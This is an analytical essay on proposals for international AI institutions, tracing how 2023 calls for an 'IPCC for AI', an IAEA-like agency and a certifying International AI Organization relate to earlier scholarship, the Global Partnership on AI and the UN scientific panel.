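# From Earlier Scholarship to the 2023 Proposals for International AI Institutions

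## The two periods of proposals, and how to tell borrowing from reinvention

In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, politicians, company executives and academics began to call for international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some wanted a panel of scientists to advise governments on the risks. Others wanted an inspectorate, a shared laboratory, or a scheme to bring the technology to poorer countries. Lawyers, political scientists and AI researchers had been working out versions of most of these ideas since about 2013, for a far smaller readership. The case for designing an institution years before governments want one depends on someone using the design later, so anyone who does or funds such research has reason to care how much the 2023 proposals drew on the earlier work.

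An international institution is a standing body or treaty secretariat through which several states act together on an issue. States set one up when they need something that none of them can supply alone, or that none would trust a rival to supply, such as an agreed account of the facts or a check on whether the others are keeping a promise. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, uses the term more loosely and also counts informal clubs of states such as the G7. The narrower sense fits most of the proposals, which describe an organisation with staff and a mandate.

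Authors in both periods kept returning to the same few existing bodies, especially four. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to assess climate change research for governments, without prescribing policy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets states pool money and scientists in one large research programme. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies so that low-income countries can vaccinate their people.

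States have alternatives to founding a new body. They can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, as American controls on chip exports do. They can also insist that existing international law covers AI, or expand the mandate of an existing organisation. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have recently leaned towards these alternatives, and that people who draw analogies with decades-old organisations often underestimate the shift.

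### The earlier scholarship

Few people wrote about international AI bodies between 2013 and 2022, and several of them wrote together. In Oxford, much of the work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, and the historian Waqar Zaidi studied the Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority, for lessons about AI. In 2019, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to humanity's survival, joined Oxford colleagues in a submission to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, with Luke Kemp as first author and Maas as a co-author. They asked for several things at once, including an expert panel, a coordinator for international AI law and a UN research organisation.

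Law scholars wrote mostly for one another. In 2013, Grant Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable grounds for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate or suspend it. Reinmar Nindler and Simon Chesterman later designed agencies for AI modeled on the IAEA. UN University, the research arm of the United Nations, published shorter pieces for a policy audience, including Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 argument for an intergovernmental panel on AI.

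A few governments were already interested. In 2018 France and Canada planned a panel modeled on the IPCC, and in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American president and Congress, recommended a technology coalition of democracies. But the proposals' readers were mostly other academics.

Maas and Villalobos count forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions across both periods. Roughly half were published in the decade before 2023 and the rest during a few months of 2023. The split is approximate because some documents contain three or four proposals each.

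### The calls of 2023

- 22 March: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, the signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- April: Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard, called in Wired for a global body to govern generative AI, a call that her centre summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight* (2023).
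- Mid-April: The investor Ian Hogarth suggested in the Financial Times that an intergovernmental organisation might take over some AI research, as Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, reported a week later.
- 18 April: The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel made their case in The Economist, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*.
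- 22 May: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of OpenAI, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for the most powerful future systems in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).
- Late May: The Elders, a group of former world leaders, urged states to cooperate on AI; they favoured a treaty to found an International AI Safety Agency.
- June and July: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an IAEA for AI and then called for a global watchdog.
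- 11 July: Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compared four possible institutions.
- 16 August: The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed three new regimes in *The AI power paradox* (2023).
- Late August: Robert Trager of Oxford and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization to certify countries' regulation.
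- Autumn: The campaigner Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility.
- 1–2 November: The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

The pause letter fits this list a little awkwardly because its signatories, now more than 31,000, asked for new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power, but not for any international body. It comes first because it put the idea of halting AI development on front pages, and the calls for international bodies followed within weeks.

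Some of the dozen calls made in 2023 came from the same people, and others were responses to earlier calls, so together they are weaker evidence of broad agreement than a dozen independent calls would be. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By July he and Chowdhury were both co-authors of the paper by Ho and colleagues. Trager worked on that paper and then led the August one. Guterres gave his support soon after the OpenAI leaders published their proposal, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

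### Two overviews

Ho and colleagues produced the fullest design of that summer. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, two more had ties to OpenAI, and the rest came from universities. The companies whose models such institutions might oversee were therefore involved in the drafting.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023) identifies eight functions before it turns to organisations. Four concern research and its spread: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and providing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The paper lists existing international efforts for only three of these functions. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were working on consensus, international standards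 organisations had started on standards, and export controls restricted chips.

They assembled four models from the gaps: a Commission on Frontier AI, which they likened to the IPCC; an Advanced AI Governance Organization, with the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among its precedents; a Frontier AI Collaborative, with Gavi as one precedent; and an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN. They identified unsolved problems with each model and did not claim that their grouping was the best one. In the post that accompanied the paper, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) added that analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology could be a useful start, but that AI would be unlike any of them.

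Maas and Villalobos catalogued other people's designs, sorting the forty-nine proposals under seven models. They also collected thirty-five historical bodies that authors commonly cite as precedents, and added twenty-four that they thought deserved more attention. Their seven models are narrower than the four of Ho and colleagues, whose Governance Organization, for example, falls under both coordination and enforcement. The table below pairs an earlier proposal with one from 2023 for each of the seven models.

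| Model | Historical example | Proposed before 2023 by | Proposed in 2023 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Miailhe; Kemp and others | Ho and colleagues; Bremmer and Suleyman |
| Political consensus and norms | OECD | Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Marcus and Reuel |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO | Kemp and others | Trager and others; Chowdhury |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Nindler; Chesterman | OpenAI; The Elders |
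| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Pauwels | Bremmer and Suleyman |
| Joint research | CERN | Slusallek; Dewey | Ho and colleagues; Miotti |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Stafford and Trager | Ho and colleagues; The Elders |

### Four explanations for a resemblance

For every kind of institution proposed in 2023, someone had proposed one of the same kind earlier, so no row of the table has an empty cell. This could have happened in four ways. The later author may have read and cited the earlier text, the same person may have written both, both authors may have modeled their proposals on the same historical body, or the later author may have had the idea independently.

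Citation is the easiest of these to check. When Ho and colleagues introduce their commission, they refer to Miailhe's 2018 article, and they cite Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan. But a reference only proves that an author knew of a text by the time of publication, and researchers often add references after they have settled the argument. Better evidence of borrowing would be a specific feature carried over, or an answer to an objection that the earlier author had raised. A missing citation is weaker still as evidence of reinvention. Essays in newspapers and magazines carry no reference lists, so the lack of citations in Hogarth or Chowdhury doesn't show what they had or hadn't read.

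Names, career histories and acknowledgements show where the same people contributed to both periods. Dafoe had written on the Baruch Plan before he co-wrote the July paper at Google DeepMind. Trager had worked with Eoghan Stafford on a bargain over access to AI, by analogy with the nuclear one, before either of his 2023 papers. Ho and colleagues thank the participants of seminars in September 2022 and June 2023 where they discussed early work. The September 2022 discussion came two months before the release of ChatGPT, so at least part of the most detailed proposal of July 2023 dates from the earlier period, and a comparison by publication date alone will miss this. Such overlap is stronger evidence of transmission than a footnote, since people reuse their own ideas whether or not they cite themselves.

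A reader who has just discovered the older literature is most likely to mistake a common historical model for borrowing. Marcus and Reuel cited the IAEA and, as a milder example, ICAO, according to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*. Bremmer and Suleyman quote the IPCC's mandate and argue from it directly to a similar body for AI. They could have written the passage without knowing of the Franco-Canadian plan or Miailhe. Claims of originality don't help identify the source, since the same essay calls for "starting from scratch" and then takes inspiration for its regimes from climate science, arms control and financial regulation. Features that the historical body lacks can help distinguish borrowing from a common model. Kemp and his co-authors wanted their panel to report every three years, a shorter cycle than the IPCC's. If a 2023 proposal had the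 same interval, Kemp would be the likelier source, but if it had only an independent panel of scientists who write assessments, the IPCC would be enough to explain it.

Independent invention is the hardest explanation to establish, because it requires ruling out the other three, and nobody can prove that an author did not read something. One positive sign would be a later author reaching the same design from a different problem, or giving the institution a different purpose. Dated drafts and first-hand accounts would be better evidence, where they exist. Similar names are poor evidence of borrowing, because anyone who wants an international organisation for AI is likely to think of a similar name. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation, a forum for discussion and soft standards, years before Trager and his colleagues gave almost the same name to a body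 that certifies countries.

More than one explanation can hold for the same proposal. The July 2023 paper cites earlier work, shares authors with it and draws on the same historical bodies, so picking a single explanation would be artificial.

The proposals are also often too vague to compare. Maas and Villalobos found that most lacked the specific attributes a working institution would need, and any two vague calls for a global AI watchdog will look alike. Resemblance is informative only in details such as who sits on the board, how it votes, what triggers an inspection, and who pays. For instance, Chowdhury wanted the companies that make or use generative AI to fund her proposed body with no conditions attached, which is not how the IAEA or the IPCC is funded. An older text would be worth tracing if it had the same funding rule, but not if it only asked for global oversight.

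## A scientific panel for AI, from the 2018 Franco-Canadian plan to the UN panel

Governments first tried to set up a scientific panel for AI in 2018, five years before the 2023 calls for one. An assessment panel like the IPCC only reports on the science, so states give up less for it than for an inspectorate or a joint laboratory. They don't have to open data centres to foreigners or contribute much money. The 2018 attempt nevertheless produced a different kind of body.

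### The International Panel on AI

On 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit, Canadian and French ministers called for an international study group on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed an independent group of government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society, with a small permanent staff. In December the two governments announced a mandate for the group at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). By then it was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and was modelled on the IPCC, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*.

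The panel resembled the IPCC only loosely. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" on principles that included human rights, diversity and economic growth. The IPCC has no comparable mandate to promote anything. The AI panel would write reports and assessments when its members requested them, so members could keep it from studying a subject by not requesting a report. Its eight sample themes covered subjects such as data privacy, trust and the future of work, none of which concerned accidents, weapons, or systems much more capable than those of the day.

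The United States was the only G7 member to object. Lynne Parker, its deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the panel could be "too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate work at the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and principles that more than forty countries had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, argued that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model of AI surveillance. Both were arguing about rules, which the panel would have had no power to make.

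France held the G7 presidency in 2019 and took the plan to the leaders' summit in Biarritz, where every member except the United States supported it, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The leaders' joint commitment, recorded in the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), doesn't mention a panel. But the leaders promised to explore ways to share "multidisciplinary research results on artificial intelligence issues and best practices" and to bring international initiatives together. This closely follows the wording of the panel's mandate, so the seven governments had agreed on much of the panel's job.

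Around the start of 2020 the plan had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and its sponsors intended to run it with support from the OECD, which partly addressed Parker's complaint. Brookings attributes the new name to the Trump administration, which wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But WIRED was already using the name when the United States was still the only holdout, so the change may have been a concession to bring the Americans in but can't have resulted from their entry.

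The United States joined the Partnership at the end of May. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of AI. According to *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, he added that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that the Partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The IPCC doesn't set standards or make policy either, so this condition still left room for an IPCC for AI. But the founding members gave the Partnership the aim to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", as Science|Business reported at the launch. This made it mainly a body for putting policy into practice, and assessing the science for governments had become secondary.

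### What the Partnership achieved

The Partnership started with fifteen members, including India, Mexico and the European Union. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran its working groups, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the 2023 pause letter, co-chaired the group on responsible AI.

According to Brookings, Canada and France still hoped the experts would become something like an IPCC for AI, and the experts expected to recommend policies. The United States and some large European governments insisted that officials at bodies like the OECD and the European Commission should handle policy, and that the Partnership should supply practical technical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that governments could use. Other members felt Canada and France controlled the work.

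The Partnership also had funding problems. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Foreign governments then found it almost impossible to pay into centres that belonged to the Canadian and French governments, and unstable funding led to high staff turnover. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Fifteen governments could easily have paid that, so the shortage probably reflects how little they wanted from the Partnership.

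The Partnership's main success was diplomatic. By 2024 it had 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, even as relations between states worsened. Meanwhile the OECD did much of the practical work, including a definition of AI, a way to classify AI systems and a method for tracking incidents. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, the two organisations combined their AI work in a partnership of 44 countries (OECD 2024). Brookings used this history to argue that the UN should reuse existing bodies rather than create new ones, so its account may favour the OECD. But the members chose the merger, and it's hard to see why they would have if the Partnership had been thriving on its own.

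### The scholars' version

Miailhe, and Kemp with his co-authors, wrote about a panel while this diplomacy was under way. The Institute for Law & AI's review presents their work as support for the Franco-Canadian plan. The earlier scholarship came before government proposals on several other ideas, but not on this one, where its value lay in how it would design the panel.

In 2018, Miailhe proposed in general terms a large, global group of experts who would inform dialogue and coordination between states and prepare the ground for global governance. Kemp and his co-authors gave their panel more specific tasks in their 2019 submission to the UN. It would measure, track and forecast progress in AI, along with the technology's uses and effects. It would also publish quick reports on special issues between its three-yearly assessments.

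A fixed schedule would have corrected a weakness in the official mandate, because governments couldn't have silenced the panel by not requesting reports. The interval was also a sensible compromise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment and the biodiversity panel, IPBES, takes three. Kemp's panel would have matched IPBES's pace and used quick reports to keep up with a much faster-moving field.

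### The panels of 2023

In 2023 the astronomer Martin Rees, with Shivaji Sondhi and K. VijayRaghavan, proposed a panel under the G20. Mustafa Suleyman, who had already proposed a scientific body as part of a package with Ian Bremmer, joined Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in proposing another panel. Two other designs from that year, the Commission on Frontier AI by Ho and colleagues and the Global AI Observatory by Geoff Mulgan and his co-authors, are detailed enough to compare with the earlier ones.

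Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation in the bodies that would run the Commission and a majority of scientists in its working groups. They saw a conflict between these aims, because the best-qualified people work at the cutting edge of AI and a panel that represents the world evenly might find it harder to reach a meaningful consensus on an uncertain and controversial subject. The official 2018 plan included government experts, industry and civil society alongside scientists, but it didn't cover this conflict.

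On what a panel should produce, the two designs went in different directions. Ho and colleagues had formal assessments in mind, on subjects that ranged from AI's use in development to dangerous capabilities in advanced systems. Because they thought there was too little research to assess, they also suggested that the Commission hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. Mulgan and his co-authors described something closer to a statistical office. Maas and Villalobos list its six activities:

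- a standardised database of AI incidents;
- a registry of crucial AI systems;
- a shared body of data on the key facts of the AI ecosystem;
- working groups on AI's impact in critical areas;
- help with legislation, including model laws;
- an annual report on the state of AI.

Kemp's panel would also have measured and tracked the technology, so the Observatory resembles the 2019 design more closely. But model laws would have taken the panel well beyond the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it.

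Ho and colleagues paid the most attention to independence from governments. They called for a clear buffer between the scientists and the policymakers who act on their states' interests. If legitimacy mattered most, they wrote, the Commission could adopt the IPCC's procedure, in which state representatives and scientists approve key documents line by line and every change must fit the underlying scientific report. The 2018 mandate had been about adopting AI responsibly, but Ho and colleagues also wanted a panel to help states prepare for systems that didn't exist yet. States might need to act together on advanced AI before its dangers materialised, they argued, and so needed some shared account of where the technology was heading.

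### The two panels that followed

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which also led to the national safety institutes, the British government announced that it would commission an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Bengio. Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, had written that summer that a broadly representative commission might fail to build consensus, and that the speed of change might require nimbler advisory panels with less institutional weight.

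The International AI Safety Report is close to what they described. It has no treaty and no member states. One government commissioned it, Bengio's team writes it, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN comments on its development, according to the UK government. Bengio was involved in both, so some influence is plausible. But the British government chose the format, and a host that wants a document in time for the next summit has its own reasons not to found an organisation.

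The advantage of this arrangement was speed. The writers finished an interim version in May 2024, six months after Bletchley and in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full report came out in January 2025, before the summit in France, and a second edition followed in 2026. The interim version summarized the evidence on general-purpose AI, and the UK government presented it as the first shared international effort to understand the risks of frontier systems. However, such a report depends on its sponsor's continued interest, and countries not invited to the summit had no obvious way to take part.

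A UN advisory body on AI, which sat from 2023 to 2024, recommended a UN scientific panel on AI. States committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly created the panel by resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which states discuss the panel's findings.

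The panel has forty members serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The members include an Iranian, an Israeli and a Russian. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel's task is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also calls itself the first global scientific body on AI, which it can do only because the governments of 2018 didn't carry out their original plan.

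The UN panel will publish an annual report, with thematic briefs in between. Kemp and his co-authors recommended the same combination to the UN in 2019, but with a main report every three years. The similarity is weak evidence that the panel's design drew on their proposal, since the IPCC also issues special reports between its main assessments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written in response to a draft resolution, suggested that working groups publish every six months and add special reports on timely topics.

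The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with findings in seven domains, from AI science to child safety. They described fast progress, with capabilities concentrated in American and Chinese companies, and warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also described what they called an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

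Delegates discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which Brookings described as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. Finlay (2026) welcomed the Dialogue in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, though she had a stake in it, since she runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led a session in Geneva. She thought that the International AI Safety Report and similar projects had largely worked in isolation and that the Dialogue could connect them. It may help that Bengio both leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

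### The objections, tested

Critics had predicted that an IPCC for AI would lack the science it needed. One critic, Roberts, cited by Maas and Villalobos, pointed out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers for one recent IPCC assessment. Maas and Villalobos thought that without decisive evidence, a panel might start disputes among AI researchers and fail to settle anything.

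Both panels published even though the science was thin. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within about a year of the resolution. The references fill nine pages, a small fraction of the IPCC's, and include a blog post by Google's chief executive and a report by the consultancy McKinsey as well as journal articles. The members can't wait for a literature like that of climate science, and a yearly cycle leaves less time for outside review than the IPCC's six or seven years. The thematic briefs get even less scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

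The text also has the weakness of not showing the disagreement expected among researchers. Ressa told reporters that the members had deliberately been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel's mandate also covers disagreements, and that forty experts from different disciplines must have had some. They asked for competing views side by side, with calibrated statements of confidence, and I think they're right.

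Because so little of the science is settled, requiring broad consensus excludes the contested questions. Governments often need the most help with those questions, such as how fast AI capabilities will grow.

Another difficulty, which more years of research wouldn't remove, is access to data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but people who study digital technology often need data that companies keep private. Joseph Bak-Coleman and his co-authors made this point when they proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology, which would cover everything from search engines to language models and have some leverage to persuade companies to share key data. The UN panel has a narrower mandate. Its members synthesise existing research, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so they depend on what companies and outside testers choose to publish.

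According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's members warn that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet rely on developers, or people close to them, for evidence about capabilities. One example is the estimate of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. The criticism is a little harsh here, because that estimate appears to come from METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI agents. But METR can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees, and the UN panel has no way to change that.

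Ho and colleagues expected states to politicise a panel. Governments might nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, and AI had no long-established discipline like climate science to hold political interests in check. The Franco-Canadian plan suggests that politicisation can start earlier, since governments disagreed about the mandate in 2019 and 2020 and changed it before any expert had written a report.

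The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more protection from government influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity, although the Secretary-General drew up the shortlist and member states made the appointments. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments filter the panel's text as they do the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, which partly answers the question. It doesn't explain how its members chose their topics, and Tucker and colleagues suspected that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflected the research interests of the most prominent members.

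Tucker and colleagues also found gaps in what the report discloses about funding and members' interests. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, pay for the panel, but the report gives no amounts or conditions. It also leaves out declarations of members' interests, which the European Medicines Agency publishes for its own experts in a searchable database. The panel's secretariat sits inside a UN office that has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues didn't claim that anyone had captured the panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended it. Most of what they asked for, such as published disclosures and a committee on conflicts of interest, would be easy to add before the 2027 report.

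American opposition will be harder to deal with. In September 2025 Kratsios, by then director of the White House science office, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. The UN panel only writes reports and has no control over AI, but the same was true of the panel his government resisted in 2019. The UN panel can publish without American support, and two Americans sit on it. But its members estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. If American companies withhold evidence that the panel needs, the US government is best placed to make them share it.

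## An agency that sets standards and certifies countries

The UN panel can describe a risk from AI, but only governments can make rules about it, and their rules tend to differ. A company could train a dangerous model where the rules are weakest and sell access to it everywhere else. Countries that compete for AI companies also have a reason to keep their rules light. From 2018, several authors proposed an agency to set common standards for national regulators. Their designs differ most in what would happen to a country that ignored the standards.

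### A forum that could gain powers later

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (2018), Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO), a new intergovernmental body in which officials, companies and academics would discuss AI and agree on standards. They revised the paper in 2020 and 2022.

It was difficult to decide how much power to give the agency. Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, started from the distinction between hard and soft law drawn by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Hard law binds states, is precise (or a court can make it so), and gives a third party authority to interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. States trust each other's promises more under hard law, but they can agree on soft law faster and change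 it more easily.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) concluded that an organisation able to make binding law, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be a better regulator than one without those powers. Violations would be hard to detect, especially for countries with little technical expertise, and states would be tempted to cheat because AI could shift the balance of power between them. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought international consensus for such an organisation was "off the table", because some uses of AI bear on national security, where states are least willing to hand over decisions, and nobody yet knew which problems the rules would have to solve.

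The IAIO would start with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. A neutral country would host it, to limit political conflict. If states gained expertise and found common ground, they could add binding powers, much as the informal arrangements around the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). They might also decide not to, since some informal bodies, such as the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, have done well without them.

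By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new organisation. They named four existing efforts that could take the role, including the OECD's AI observatory and the Global Partnership on AI, and said adding another body would be counterproductive if one of these could do the job. The OECD and the Partnership later merged their AI work, creating something close to the proposed forum. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith had wanted a body that represented the whole international community, and the merged forum has not become a regulator. Their plan relied on familiarity to build consensus for binding rules, and it included no penalty for countries that ignored the standards in the meantime.

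### Certificates with trade behind them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to enforce standards without giving an international agency much power. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions, in practice countries, and leave individual firms and AI projects to national regulators. Certified countries would refuse certain trade with uncertified ones. The agency would need no special treaty authority because each country would impose the penalties through its own trade law.

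The authors borrowed this division of labour from three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.
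- The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states against its shipping standards. It can't punish anyone, but ports elsewhere can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, examines countries' laws and also whether the authorities apply them, judged by eleven outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list.

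Trager and colleagues left out military AI because, they argued, private companies were building most of the leading models and arms control would take much longer to negotiate. Within civilian AI, they focused on frontier models that could threaten public safety, because states' interests overlap most there. Their scheme would work in five steps.

1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and agree with other states on minimum standards.
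2. A group of like-minded states founds the IAIO, which writes standards for regulators, AI firms and data centres. In the version that the authors sketched, each country would license large training projects, the firms behind them and the biggest data centres.
3. The IAIO examines each country. It checks that national law contains the standards and that the regulator is able to enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and models to those countries.
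5. After some lead time, the IAIO makes these trade laws a condition of certification.

The fifth step makes enforcement a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the state that does it, so each state prefers to let others act. Under the IAIO, a country that kept trading freely with uncertified partners would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would happen by default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. The paper notes that this stricter agreement needs more political will at the start, and that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow until only the voluntary version or no agreement at all remained.

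Each state would inspect its own companies to protect trade secrets. Anyone who checks the safety of an advanced model closely enough may learn how to build one, and states with leading companies don't want rivals' nationals to learn this. A state without the means to inspect could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own courts and officials would still punish violations. This would also let poorer countries join without building a full regulator.

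### An uncertified country, step by step

Suppose a middle-income country has no AI regulator and therefore no certificate, and a company there orders several thousand AI chips from an American supplier. American export officials refuse permission because the country is uncertified. The company then tries a seller in another certified country, but that seller's government also refuses, because members of the scheme have agreed not to undercut one another's refusals. Trager and colleagues took this practice from existing export control groups.

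A second company in the same country already has chips. It has trained a model, used it to build a tool that reads X-rays, and wants to sell the tool in France. French officials block the sale, however safe the tool is, because the company trained the model in an uncertified country. They would also block a French firm's product built on the same model, since the rule covers the whole supply chain.

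To get certified, the country can pass a licensing law, borrow experts from the IAIO, and ask the agency to monitor the two companies. France then admits the X-ray tool, but the country may still not get the chips. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict them for other reasons.

The export ban would be easier to enforce than the import ban. Chips are physical goods, and a small number of countries dominate their supply, so a refusal to sell them is hard to get around. A model is a file, and the company with the X-ray tool could offer it to French hospitals over the internet. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to evolve to cope with it. The scheme would therefore depend mainly on the export ban, which would be weakest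 against a country that already had enough chips.

### The other designs of 2023

The central idea of the August paper had already appeared in July, when Lewis Ho and colleagues mentioned that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without a certificate, as they do with flights. They presented this as one possible incentive to join the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers.

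In their July paper, Ho and colleagues ranked the possible checks by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive would be for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Next would be audits of national regulation on the ICAO or FATF model. The most intrusive would be inspections of large data centres, partly like the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues left the choice open, while Trager and colleagues chose audits of national regulation. The table below compares the three detailed designs.

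| Design | Powers | Members | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO of Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Recommends non-binding standards; binding powers possible later | States, with companies and academics taking part | None at first |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization of Ho and colleagues | Sets standards, helps states apply them, may monitor compliance | States, possibly with companies and civil society; a smaller club could start | Left open; import bans or access to AI as possible levers |
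| IAIO of Trager and colleagues | Sets minimum standards and certifies countries | Like-minded states first, then others; board includes experts and civil society | Members' own trade laws |

Two calls from April 2023 made related proposals, though neither was worked out in detail. For their International Agency for AI, Marcus and Reuel cited two precedents that differ in how they check compliance, since the IAEA sends in its own inspectors while ICAO audits governments. Chowdhury went furthest, proposing a global body that would have from the start the binding powers Erdélyi and Goldsmith had put off until states agreed on them.

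Ho and colleagues cited both essays as proposals for the kind of organisation they described, whereas Maas and Villalobos put them under different models. Given this disagreement, the details of these short essays probably don't settle how to classify them.

### A shared name without a citation

Trager and colleagues' August paper doesn't cite Erdélyi and Goldsmith, and neither does the July paper. But the August paper also doesn't cite Marcus and Reuel's essay, even though Reuel co-wrote both, so a missing citation is only weak evidence that Trager and colleagues didn't know a work.

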